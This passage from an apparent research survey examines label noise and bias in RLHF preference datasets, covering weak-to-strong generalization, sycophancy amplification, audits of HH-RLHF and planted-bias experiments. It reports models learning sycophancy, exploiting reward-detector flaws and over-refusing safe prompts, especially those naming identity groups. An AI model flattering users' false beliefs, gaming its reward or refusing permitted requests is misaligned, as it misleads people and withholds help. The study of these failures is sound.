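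error after training on noisy labels − lowest achievable error ≤ 3Cρ + 4G(n)

Here n is the number of examples, and G(n) shrinks toward zero as n grows. C is the most that reversing a label can change the loss on one example. Labellers may reverse the two kinds of label at different rates, and ρ is an upper bound on the sum of those rates. More data shrinks the second term but does not change the first. Im and Grigas also prove that, in the worst case, any method that relies only on the noisy labels keeps an error proportional to the noise. Avoiding that error requires either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

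Some patterned errors are harmless, though. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, under mild assumptions, the best classifier can stay the same when the error rate varies from example to example. Suppose labellers err on 10 percent of easy medical questions and 40 percent of hard ones, without favouring either answer. The correct label is still the more common one for both kinds of question, so the true pattern fits the labels best. In the length example, the overall error rate is only 30 percent, but labellers are wrong on 75 percent of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better, so the wrong label is more common for those pairs.

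The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that filters for selecting correctly labelled examples generally work when labelling errors depend on the example, but can do considerably worse than when errors are spread evenly, because they confuse correct labels with wrong ones.

The biased labels in the length example still contain useful information, since all 100 labels for a shorter answer are correct. A developer who knew that the labellers err only toward length could keep those 100 pairs and ask other people to recheck the other 900. But the developer can't tell the direction of the error from the counts alone. The totals would be the same if the longer answer were better in all 1,000 pairs and the labellers had mislabelled 100 of them at random. In that case, the "longer wins" filter would remove exactly the errors.

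Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a related result for models that learn from several imperfect supervisors. They construct two worlds in which a pair of supervisors behaves the same way on unlimited unlabelled data, but the best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ, but not what error they share. This limits what a developer can gain by pooling AI judges, as the Skywork-Reward-V2 team did.

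A supervisor's accuracy can also be a poor predictor of what a model will learn from it. Li and Cai show that the model inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A model probably inherits a preference for length, because length is easy to represent.

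Their result on clean labels is more encouraging. The number of clean labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many comparisons between them remain unresolved, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. It doesn't grow with the size of the model's internal representation. These proofs cover linear learners with squared loss, so they are only suggestive for a language model. If a developer in the length example had careful labels for just 30 of the 900 pairs, chosen at random, about ten would contradict the original labels, and the chance of finding no contradiction would be below one in 100,000. The check would show that the original labels contain errors, but the developer would still have to work out which of the other 870 are wrong. One approach is to build the filter on separately verified labels, as the Skywork team did.

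Asking the original labellers again would not help. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) recommends collecting several labels for rare examples instead of dropping them, which helps when the extra labels are more often right than wrong. In the length example, a majority vote of three labellers would be wrong 84 percent of the time when the shorter answer is better.

### What a pretrained scorer adds

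A serious objection to the length example is that a real scorer has learned from a vast amount of text before it sees any preference label, and may already represent the difference between a good short answer and a bad long one. If so, pretraining supplies the outside information.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this idea at OpenAI, with small models in the role of the labellers. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

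(student's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (ceiling − small model's accuracy)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the small model scores 60 percent, the student (the large model trained on the small model's labels) scores 70, and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the small model and the ceiling. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

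The kind of error mattered as well as the number. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues built a student that could reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student did substantially better than its labels. In another experiment, they reversed the labels of the examples with the longest prompts, and the student picked up these errors much faster than it picked up a small model's natural mistakes. In the extreme case, they wrote the supervisor's label into the prompt, and average recovery fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks.

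They also tried a filter that kept only the 5 to 20 percent of labels in which the small model was most confident. It helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate, but the benefit disappeared once accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent. A loss that reinforced the student's own confident predictions worked much better on the language tasks, raising recovery to nearly 80 percent with the weakest supervisor and largest student.

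Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can correct its teacher. Suppose a wrongly labelled question has many paraphrases with correct labels. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong, so the correct answer fits the training data better. The proof assumes that the teacher mislabels fewer than half the examples in each class. The length example violates this assumption, and the mechanism may then work in reverse, because a correctly labelled pair in which the shorter answer wins has mostly mislabelled neighbours.

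Another line of theory relates the student's improvement to its disagreement with the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the relation as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε)

where ε is a remainder that can cancel the gain. The remainder matters a great deal. In the length example, the scorer disagrees with 10 percent of the labels and is wrong each time, so its error rate is 40 percent against the labellers' 30. The inequality holds only if ε is at least 20 points. Disagreement with the labellers is therefore no evidence that a scorer has improved on them.

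Researchers still dispute why students improve. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work: the student has greater capacity, is more strongly regularised (constrained to discourage overfitting), or stops training before it absorbs the teacher's errors. The paper studies a setting without these advantages, and its explanation depends partly on the number of examples the teacher labels.

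Whether a student model improves on its teacher also depends on the mix of examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses data in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer, as grass usually accompanies cows in photographs. A minority of examples break the link. Given enough examples, the student always improves on the teacher if this minority makes up the same share of the teacher's training data as of the data the teacher labels for the student. If the shares differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited data. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident gave consistent gains on image benchmarks. However, the theory assumes that the labels used to train the teacher contain only random noise, which makes the problem easier than correcting people who share a preference.

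Methods that draw on a pretrained model's knowledge may also pick up the wrong feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that try to draw truthful judgements from a pretrained model without labels for the task. They paired right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one solution in each pair at random. Performance fell because the methods tended to identify the solution the character agreed with instead of the correct one. On political statements, most methods found political leaning more readily than factual accuracy. Combining several predictors helped only partly.

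Some preferences can't be recovered from pretraining. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested its method on pairs of poems in which the preferred poem always mentioned the sun. The model wasn't told about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. A pretrained scorer might likewise fail to apply a company's own rule about when to refuse a medical question, unless the developer supplies the rule.

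More recent work shows that this approach can go far but is fragile. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents at Anthropic. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap after a week of tuning earlier methods, while the agents recovered 0.97 within five days. Several of the agents' methods used information from the strong model itself. One recovered 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's internal representations, along with some other measures. In the length example, a filter like this could easily favour the labels that fit "longer wins".

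Another of the agents' methods combined each weak label with the strong model's own preference between the two answers, and recovered 0.78. When Wen and colleagues applied the same idea to production data for Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would help.

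The search that produced the 0.97 figure used outside information, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions and receive a score based on the correct labels, though they couldn't see the labels themselves. Those labels came from preference datasets, so a high score can't show that a method removes a bias the datasets share. A pretrained scorer can correct its labellers where it contains more information than they have about the quality in question and training makes it use that information, but its size alone doesn't guarantee either condition.

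### How optimization enlarges a bias

A bias that looks small in the filtered labels can have a large effect on the final model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out this effect for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, called a KL penalty:

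π(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_base(y) is the starting model's probability of answer y, r(y) is the learned reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and so stronger optimization. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this quantity.) Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. The change in the rate of agreement is then

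change = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers, and it is positive if the agreeing answers have larger exponential weights on average than the correcting ones.

Suppose a user writes that paracetamol must be safe at any dose because supermarkets sell it. The starting model agrees 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than a correcting one. If β is 0.1, optimization multiplies the weight of agreeing answers relative to correcting ones by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises the rate of agreement to 65 percent. If the starting model were already confident of the facts and agreed only 1 percent of the time, the rate would rise only to 7 percent.

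Under weak optimization, the condition becomes a simple comparison of means. Agreement increases on a prompt if

average reward of agreeing answers > average reward of correcting answers

Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap. It can wrongly predict the effect of strong optimization, where a few very high scores dominate. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 99 percent of agreeing answers score 0 and 1 percent score 3. Correcting answers have the higher average, and optimization with β at 1 favours them. With stronger optimization, with β at 0.25, the rare agreeing answers that score 3 dominate, and agreement increases.

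The gap comes from the labels, and specifically from pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labellers' preferences exactly, the sign of the gap is the sign of

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair. Counting votes can give the wrong sign. If labellers favour agreement 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, they choose agreement in 54 percent of judgements overall. Yet B is about −0.09, because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

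To find out how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

Their proposed correction subtracts an agreement penalty from the reward whenever the user's belief is false:

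corrected reward = r − c · A, with c = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers. In the paracetamol example, c is 0.2, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreement. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would produce. The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove what the starting model already had.

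Calculating c for each prompt would be impractical at scale, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Either version needs an agreement detector and a way to tell which beliefs are false. Neither comes from the preference labels, so the penalty is another way of bringing in outside information. The model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false belief through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues did not test their minimal penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy.

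### From a three-point shift to a 77 percent preference

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies similar mathematics to another possible source of bias, the labeller's condition at the time of judging. Someone who has spent hours reading about abuse or self-harm may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. If 20 percent of judgements come from people in this state, and the state raises their chance of preferring the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall rate of preferring that answer rises by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 percent.

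As with length bias, more labels don't remove this shift. Shared working conditions also reduce the information in each label. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, so they provide only as much statistical information as about 48 independent labellers. The shift stays at 3 points but is harder to detect.

A reward model that fits the shifted preference exactly learns a reward difference of

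log(0.53/0.47) − log(0.50/0.50) ≈ 0.12

Optimization then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/β). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give this general formula but no value for β, so the following example is separate from their paper. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 3.3. If the two answers start out equally likely, the comforting one ends up at about 77 percent and the other at about 23 percent.

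Keeping only unanimous pairs would raise the figure further, because it strengthens a shared bias. In the same illustration, if three independent labellers judge each pair, about 59 percent of the remaining labels favour comfort. The reward difference triples to 0.36, and with the same penalty, the split becomes 97 percent to 3 percent.

### Best-of-n sampling as a selection step

In best-of-n sampling, a model produces n answers and a scorer picks the best. The LLM-jp-4 developers picked their chosen answers this way, with n at 4. Shapira and colleagues show that it changes the rate of agreement by

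change = n · Cov(A, U^(n−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Only the ranking matters, not the size of the gap. If a model has just two possible answers, equally likely and with fixed scores, the higher-scoring one wins 75 percent of the time with two draws and 94 percent with four. That is true whether it leads by 0.12 points or by 12.

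A small scoring advantage has little effect on which answer wins, because real answers vary in many other ways. Suppose the scores of a comforting answer and a plainer one each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and comfort adds 0.12. The comforting answer then wins only about 53 percent of the time. A strong bias can have a much larger effect. If 20 percent of a model's answers agree with a false belief and the scorer always ranks agreement first, 59 percent of the chosen answers in a best-of-four dataset will agree with the belief. Almost none of the rejected answers will, since that requires all four candidates to agree.

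When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-n sampling to real models, sycophancy changed in the predicted direction. As n increased, it rose on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on prompts where correcting answers did. Stronger selection can therefore reduce a bias or amplify it, depending on what the scorer rewards.

### Assumptions and missing quantities

The sycophancy theorems assume unlimited preference data, a reward model that can give any score to any answer, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models share their parameters across all prompts, so they fit each preference imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues allow for this with a safety margin, which can be large compared with a subtle bias. If all the preference probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, an average error of one percentage point in the reward model's predictions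 requires a margin of 0.11 in log-odds. A bias of 0.12, the size in the labeller-state example, would be just enough to guarantee a reward gap in the same direction.

The figures of 77 and 97 percent also depend on the chosen penalty. With β at 1 instead of 0.1, a reward difference of 0.12 gives only a 53 to 47 percent split. Limited training time and model capacity would also change the result, and a model can exploit other flaws in the reward.

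Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements of the labeller effect. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. They present their values for the share of affected judgements, the size of the shift and the correlation between labellers as illustrative. They propose checking whether preferences drift during a working session or after exposure to distressing prompts, but public datasets often lack the labeller identities and work histories this requires.

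The most important unknown for a filter is the error rate within each kind of pair. A dataset with 30 percent wrong labels could resemble either version of the 1,000-pair example, and the same filter would improve one version and worsen the other. Determining which version the dataset resembles requires reference labels for a sample that includes both pairs the filter keeps and pairs it drops.

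## Audits of published preference datasets

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read a sample of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) to find out what errors it contained. They believed this was the first outside audit of any preference dataset. By then, developers had trained more than 200 public models on HH-RLHF.

### What the harmlessness labels reward

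Anthropic collected the dataset in two parts. For the helpful part, about 73 percent of the data, crowd workers asked a model for advice and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two, judging only harmfulness. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get varied prompts. Some workers wrote about violent crime and another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, but all the resulting pairs count equally in training.

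Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to draw up categories, then sorted a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen answers by hand. They accepted each worker's idea of harm and checked only whether the chosen answer declined to go along with the harm. Only 11.8 percent did so acceptably, by refusing or explaining the problem. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, by producing a string of symbols, repeating the question or asking what the user meant. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful and were chosen because the other answer was worse.

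These labels may still be correct. The fault lies in the instructions and the candidate answers. Anthropic asked labellers which answer was more harmful, and a row of punctuation marks is less harmful than instructions for a crime. Careful labellers with the same instructions would make the same choice, so a filter for wrong labels would keep such a pair.

The counts don't show how much the labellers favoured failed answers, since the audit covered only the preferred answers and the models may have failed often. Only one of the paper's authors read each conversation. The share of harmful preferred answers is also hard to reconcile with GPT-4o-mini's classification, mentioned earlier, of 87.2 percent of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe. That check may have covered a different part of the dataset, or the two assessments may have used different thresholds for harm.

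### Needless refusals and identity terms

To find out what models learn from these labels, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small language models with DPO. They picked older models without extensive safety training, so that any refusals would come from the dataset. They then tested the models on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts used to check whether a model refuses safe questions too. Each cell below gives the percentage of safe prompts refused, then the percentage of unsafe prompts refused.

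| Model | Helpful part only | Full dataset | Without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

After training on the full dataset, all three models refused many more unsafe prompts, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Some of these were not real refusals, because the test searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and so also counted replies in which a model apologised for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of GPT-2 Large's outputs after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1 percent after training on the helpful part alone. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute this to the failed answers among the preferred responses. Their explanation is plausible, but they did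 not test it by training a model without those answers.

Refusal rates also differed depending on which group of people a prompt mentioned. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part of the dataset, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpful part. The researchers inserted 50 identity terms, one at a time, into each of 50 test prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92 percent of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 percent of those that mentioned Hispanic people. It refused 30 percent of those with "young" and 20 percent of those with "older". As with the skewed paracetamol prompts, this can happen even when every label is correct.

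The last column of the table shows the results after Chehbouni and colleagues removed every pair whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms. Refusals of safe prompts fell for almost all the groups. Results on XSTest were mixed. GPT-2 Large's refusal rate fell by about 11 points on safe prompts but also by 12 points on unsafe ones, and Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts than before. They did not test removing the same number of pairs at random, so some of the change may come from having less safety data. They present the filtered dataset as a test of their explanation, not as an improved dataset.

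### Five biases of style

Labels can also favour a particular style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five such biases: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

A preference for long answers is weak evidence of bias by itself, because long answers often contain more information. To isolate each bias, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, for instance to make it longer without changing anything else, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other rather than with the original. If GPT-4o's rewriting makes every text a little smoother, both versions benefit equally and the effect cancels out.

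The study used 100 such pairs for each bias and took the majority view of three people as the reference label. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, disagreed with that majority in 39.4 percent of cases. The disagreement rate was above 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, and about 15 percent for list formatting. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for people. Three commercial models used as judges preferred the more agreeable version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about half for people.

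The human majority is an unreliable reference for some of these biases. The published agreement rates imply that the three people were unanimous on only about one in six of the length pairs and fewer than one in four of the pairs testing agreement with the user. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous on one pair in four. Some of the 39.4 percent is therefore probably noise in the human votes, although participants could also answer "tie", which may have lowered the unanimity rates. The majority is more reliable for vagueness, with unanimity on more than half the pairs, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

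Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was a list, the labels favoured it 65.5 percent of the time; the figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. These imbalances do not explain the models' biases well, because the larger one came with less disagreement between models and people. Lists had the lowest disagreement, since people liked them too. For jargon, the models' preferences differed from the majority's in more than half of the cases.

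Similarly, across the five biases, having more of the feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Small imbalances can grow in training, as the theory predicts, so ranking these two problems by their size in the data would have put them in the wrong order.

### Repair by adding pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with a feature such as jargon is rejected, rather than filtering out some of the pairs in which it is chosen. They took pairs where neither answer contained the feature, used GPT-4o to write it into the rejected answer, and left the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained the existing reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per bias, in some cases mixed with ordinary conversations.

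The 1,000-pair length example shows why this might work. There, "longer wins" matched 900 labels and the true pattern matched 700. Suppose a developer adds 800 pairs in which a padded answer correctly loses to a shorter one. "Longer wins" now matches 900 of 1,800 labels, no better than chance, while the true pattern matches 1,500. The developer doesn't have to find the 300 wrong labels, which remain in the data, but does have to know which bias to look for. Any error in the original label also carries over to the added pairs, since a wrongly rejected answer may still be the better one after padding.

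The repair lowered average disagreement with the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It also cut the average gap between how often the models and people favoured the altered version from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Disagreement on length fell by 3.4 points, but the confidence interval ranged from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0.

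Disagreement rose for the other two biases, from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for agreement with the user. These increases are also within the margin of error, but Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for them. The reward models already favored lists about as much as people did, and favored agreement somewhat less, so training on the new pairs made them favor both less than people do. A developer who adds contrasting examples to correct a bias needs to know how strong people's own preference is, or the examples can introduce the opposite bias.

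### Editing the reward model

Another option is to leave the data alone and change the reward model after training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only its last step, which turns a list of numbers h, the model's internal summary of an answer, into a score:

score = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights and b a constant. For each attribute on a preset list, such as length or confidence, the method finds a direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases. It then reduces the part of w that lies along C:

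w′ = w − λ · ((w · C) / (C · C)) · C

Suppose w is (2, 1) and length appears only in the first number, so C is (1, 0). A padded answer with h = (3, 1) scores 7, and a better, shorter one with h = (1, 2) scores 4. Setting λ to 1 changes the weights to (0, 1), and the shorter answer wins 2 to 1. If λ is only 0.5, the weights become (1, 1) and the padded answer still wins 4 to 3.

The method sets the strength λ to the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, it then selects which attributes to correct based on how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much the edit would change the scores. This selection requires no labels.

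Averaged over five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on rewritten pairs mixed with ordinary data, a method close to the repair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, and gained 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points. The 18-point gain, on a test where style conflicts with people's choices, only brought the models from 32.8 to 50.8 percent, which is about chance.

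The edit also affected the language models trained with the reward. Training Qwen3-4B with one of the original reward models raised its average answer length from 274 to 331 words, while training with the edited version raised it only to 285. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated the answers trained with the edited version as less verbose, less sycophantic and slightly higher in quality.

Editing takes much less computation than retraining, but like adding pairs, it only addresses attributes that someone has listed beforehand. The limit on lost accuracy may also restrict the edit where the labels are worst. Accuracy is measured on held-out pairs from the Skywork dataset, in which Bharadwaj and colleagues found labels leaning toward lists and jargon, so removing a bias that helps the model predict those labels lowers measured accuracy. Editing leaves the labels unchanged, so it doesn't help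 a developer who trains on them directly with DPO.

### When the label and the reward model disagree

*When Data is the Algorithm* compared the preference labels in five public DPO datasets with a reward model's scores. In four of the datasets, the labels and scores agreed on only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a set of programming examples in which the rejected version contains deliberately inserted bugs.

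Agreement in that range can occur whether the labels or the reward model are more accurate. If the labels are right on 90 percent of pairs, the reward model is right on 80 percent, and their errors are independent, the two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent. They still agree on 74 percent if these accuracies are swapped. Of the 26 disagreements in every 100 pairs, the label is right in 18 in the first case and in 8 in the second.

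If the developer then drops the disputed pairs, the remaining labels are 97 percent correct in both cases. Reversing the disputed labels instead makes every label match the reward model's preference, which lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 percent in the first case and raises it from 80 to 90 percent in the second. The 97 percent figure assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of the errors in the original labels.

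The paper calls its reward model independent, but it probably isn't, because its training data included UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets, and HH-RLHF. TuluDPO, another of the five, overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. The researchers also tried a Skywork reward model on two of the datasets and got a similar spread of reward margins. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't show that both models score the rejected response higher in the same pairs.

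Many pairs may contain no error because neither answer is clearly better. In UltraFeedback, both answers sometimes have the same grade and the winner is chosen arbitrarily, and many pairs in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, contain answers of nearly equal quality. People also judge the same answers differently, so even a perfect reward model would match only 73 percent of individual verdicts when the two answers' scores differ by one point.

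Training results offer some indirect evidence. Dropping the pairs with reversed scores from a newer version of HelpSteer raised average benchmark results by 0.7 points for one model and 0.4 for another, while keeping only the pairs with large reward gaps lowered them by 1.1 and 0.7. The reversed pairs were probably less useful on average, but near-ties would explain that as well as wrong labels would. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, so they don't measure refusals. On a larger mixture of datasets, filtering by reward alone did not beat the best unfiltered dataset. To beat it, the researchers also had to select for prompt quality and restore examples from neglected kinds of task.

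### From a pattern to its cause

These audits all began with a suspicion about what might be wrong, but in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) tried to start without one. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the difference between two answers using a few active features from a list of 32, and had a language model describe each feature. They then calculated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held equal.

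A developer who pools HH-RLHF with votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, trains the model on contradictory preferences about refusal. Going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF, while refusing a request lowered it by 31 points in the LMArena votes. Being evasive or uncertain also lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points across HH-RLHF as a whole, so the preference for failed answers in its harmless part wasn't general.

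Figures like these show that a pattern exists and how large it is. Movva and colleagues caution that a feature correlated with people's choices may not have caused them, though a model can learn it either way. Testing whether the pattern then caused a model's behaviour requires training runs with and without it, like the comparison with identity terms removed.

An audit also can't show whether a filter would remove the pattern. That requires applying the filter and measuring the result against reference labels. Movva and colleagues took this further step with LMArena, relabelling the harmful examples in which users had voted against a refusal. The safety score on RewardBench 2, a later version of the general test, rose by 37 percent without any loss in overall performance. But the researchers had to judge for themselves that the votes were wrong, because the votes alone couldn't show this,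 and the benchmark's labels reflect the same judgment.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of human feedback and found that labellers' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction rather than being random. Removing the most inconsistent labellers flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Consistent labellers may be more careful, but they can also share a bias, so the flips alone don't show which verdicts were right or whether the filtering improved the dataset.

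## Experiments with deliberately planted labelling bias

An audit can find labels that look wrong, but it can't show how many wrong labels a filter misses, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can get such a list by planting the errors themselves. They reverse some labels in a preference dataset according to a rule, such as "the longer answer wins", and run a filter without giving it the list of changes. Then they count how many planted errors the filter caught and how many untouched pairs it flagged by mistake.

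Only the planted errors can be counted exactly. The untouched pairs still contain the original labellers' mistakes, so some apparent false alarms will be real errors. A filter that finds planted errors may also do worse on real ones, since human mistakes are rarely as regular as those generated by a rule.

### A planted preference for long or flattering answers

Min and colleagues used this design to test influence functions, which estimate how each training pair changes a reward model's loss on a validation set. Their pairs came from the helpful part of HH-RLHF, so the results give no direct evidence about refusals.

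For the length experiment, Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs and, in a fifth of them, made the longer answer the chosen one wherever it wasn't already. This reversed 6.56 percent of all labels. For the sycophancy experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated from 1 to 5 how far each answer flattered the user or leaned towards the user's opinion. Min and colleagues then reversed the label wherever the rejected answer was more sycophantic than the chosen one by less than 1.5 points, which changed 4.17 percent of the labels in another 15,000 pairs. In a pilot check, language-model ratings correlated with those of two researchers at 0.56, and the two researchers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62, so the planted sycophancy only roughly matches what people would recognise as sycophancy.

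The researchers trained a reward model on each corrupted dataset, computed an influence score for every pair and flagged the pairs above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more planted errors but also flags more untouched pairs. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn planted error scores higher than a randomly drawn untouched pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If two planted errors score 5 and 2, and three untouched pairs score 4, 1 and 0, the planted error scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83.

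| Detector | What it measures | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect of the pair on the validation loss | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Confidence | The reward model's probability for the chosen answer | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy | The reward model's uncertainty between the two answers | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance of the pair's internal activations from the validation average | 0.576 | 0.560 |
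| Nearest neighbours | Distance of those activations from the closest validation pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence functions did better than the last two detectors, even though Min and colleagues gave those detectors an advantage by using whichever network layer produced the best result. Influence functions also beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which read both answers and picked the more helpful one. At the same rate of false alarms, the lead over GPT-4o in planted errors caught was 5.3 percent for length and 14.8 percent for sycophancy.

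Because planted errors are rare, even a detector with an AUC of 0.80 raises many false alarms. At the threshold that catches 80 percent of the planted length errors, the detector correctly passes 66.4 percent of the untouched pairs. It flags about 790 of the 984 planted errors along with about 4,700 other pairs. The same threshold for sycophancy catches about 500 planted errors and flags more than 7,300 other pairs. A developer who deleted everything flagged would lose over a third of the data in the first case and over half in the second.

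The planted length bias was also mild. Min and colleagues reversed about one in five of the labels that favoured the shorter answer, leaving about four original labels for every planted error. In the earlier 1,000-pair example, wrong labels outnumber correct ones by three to one where the shorter answer is better, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a dataset like that.

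### The examples that define an error

The results in the table depend on the validation sets described earlier, which for length contain only pairs with a short chosen answer. When Min and colleagues used the 3,492 validation pairs in which the chosen answer was longer, the AUC fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing, because the planted errors tended to score lower than the untouched pairs. A developer who removed the highest-scoring pairs would mostly discard correct labels and keep the planted errors, which would amplify the bias. With the two sets combined, the detector still worked, but less well than with the short-answer set alone.

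For both validation sets, Min and colleagues selected original HH-RLHF labels by length rather than collecting better judgements. The filter worked because they had outside knowledge of which way the planted errors were biased.

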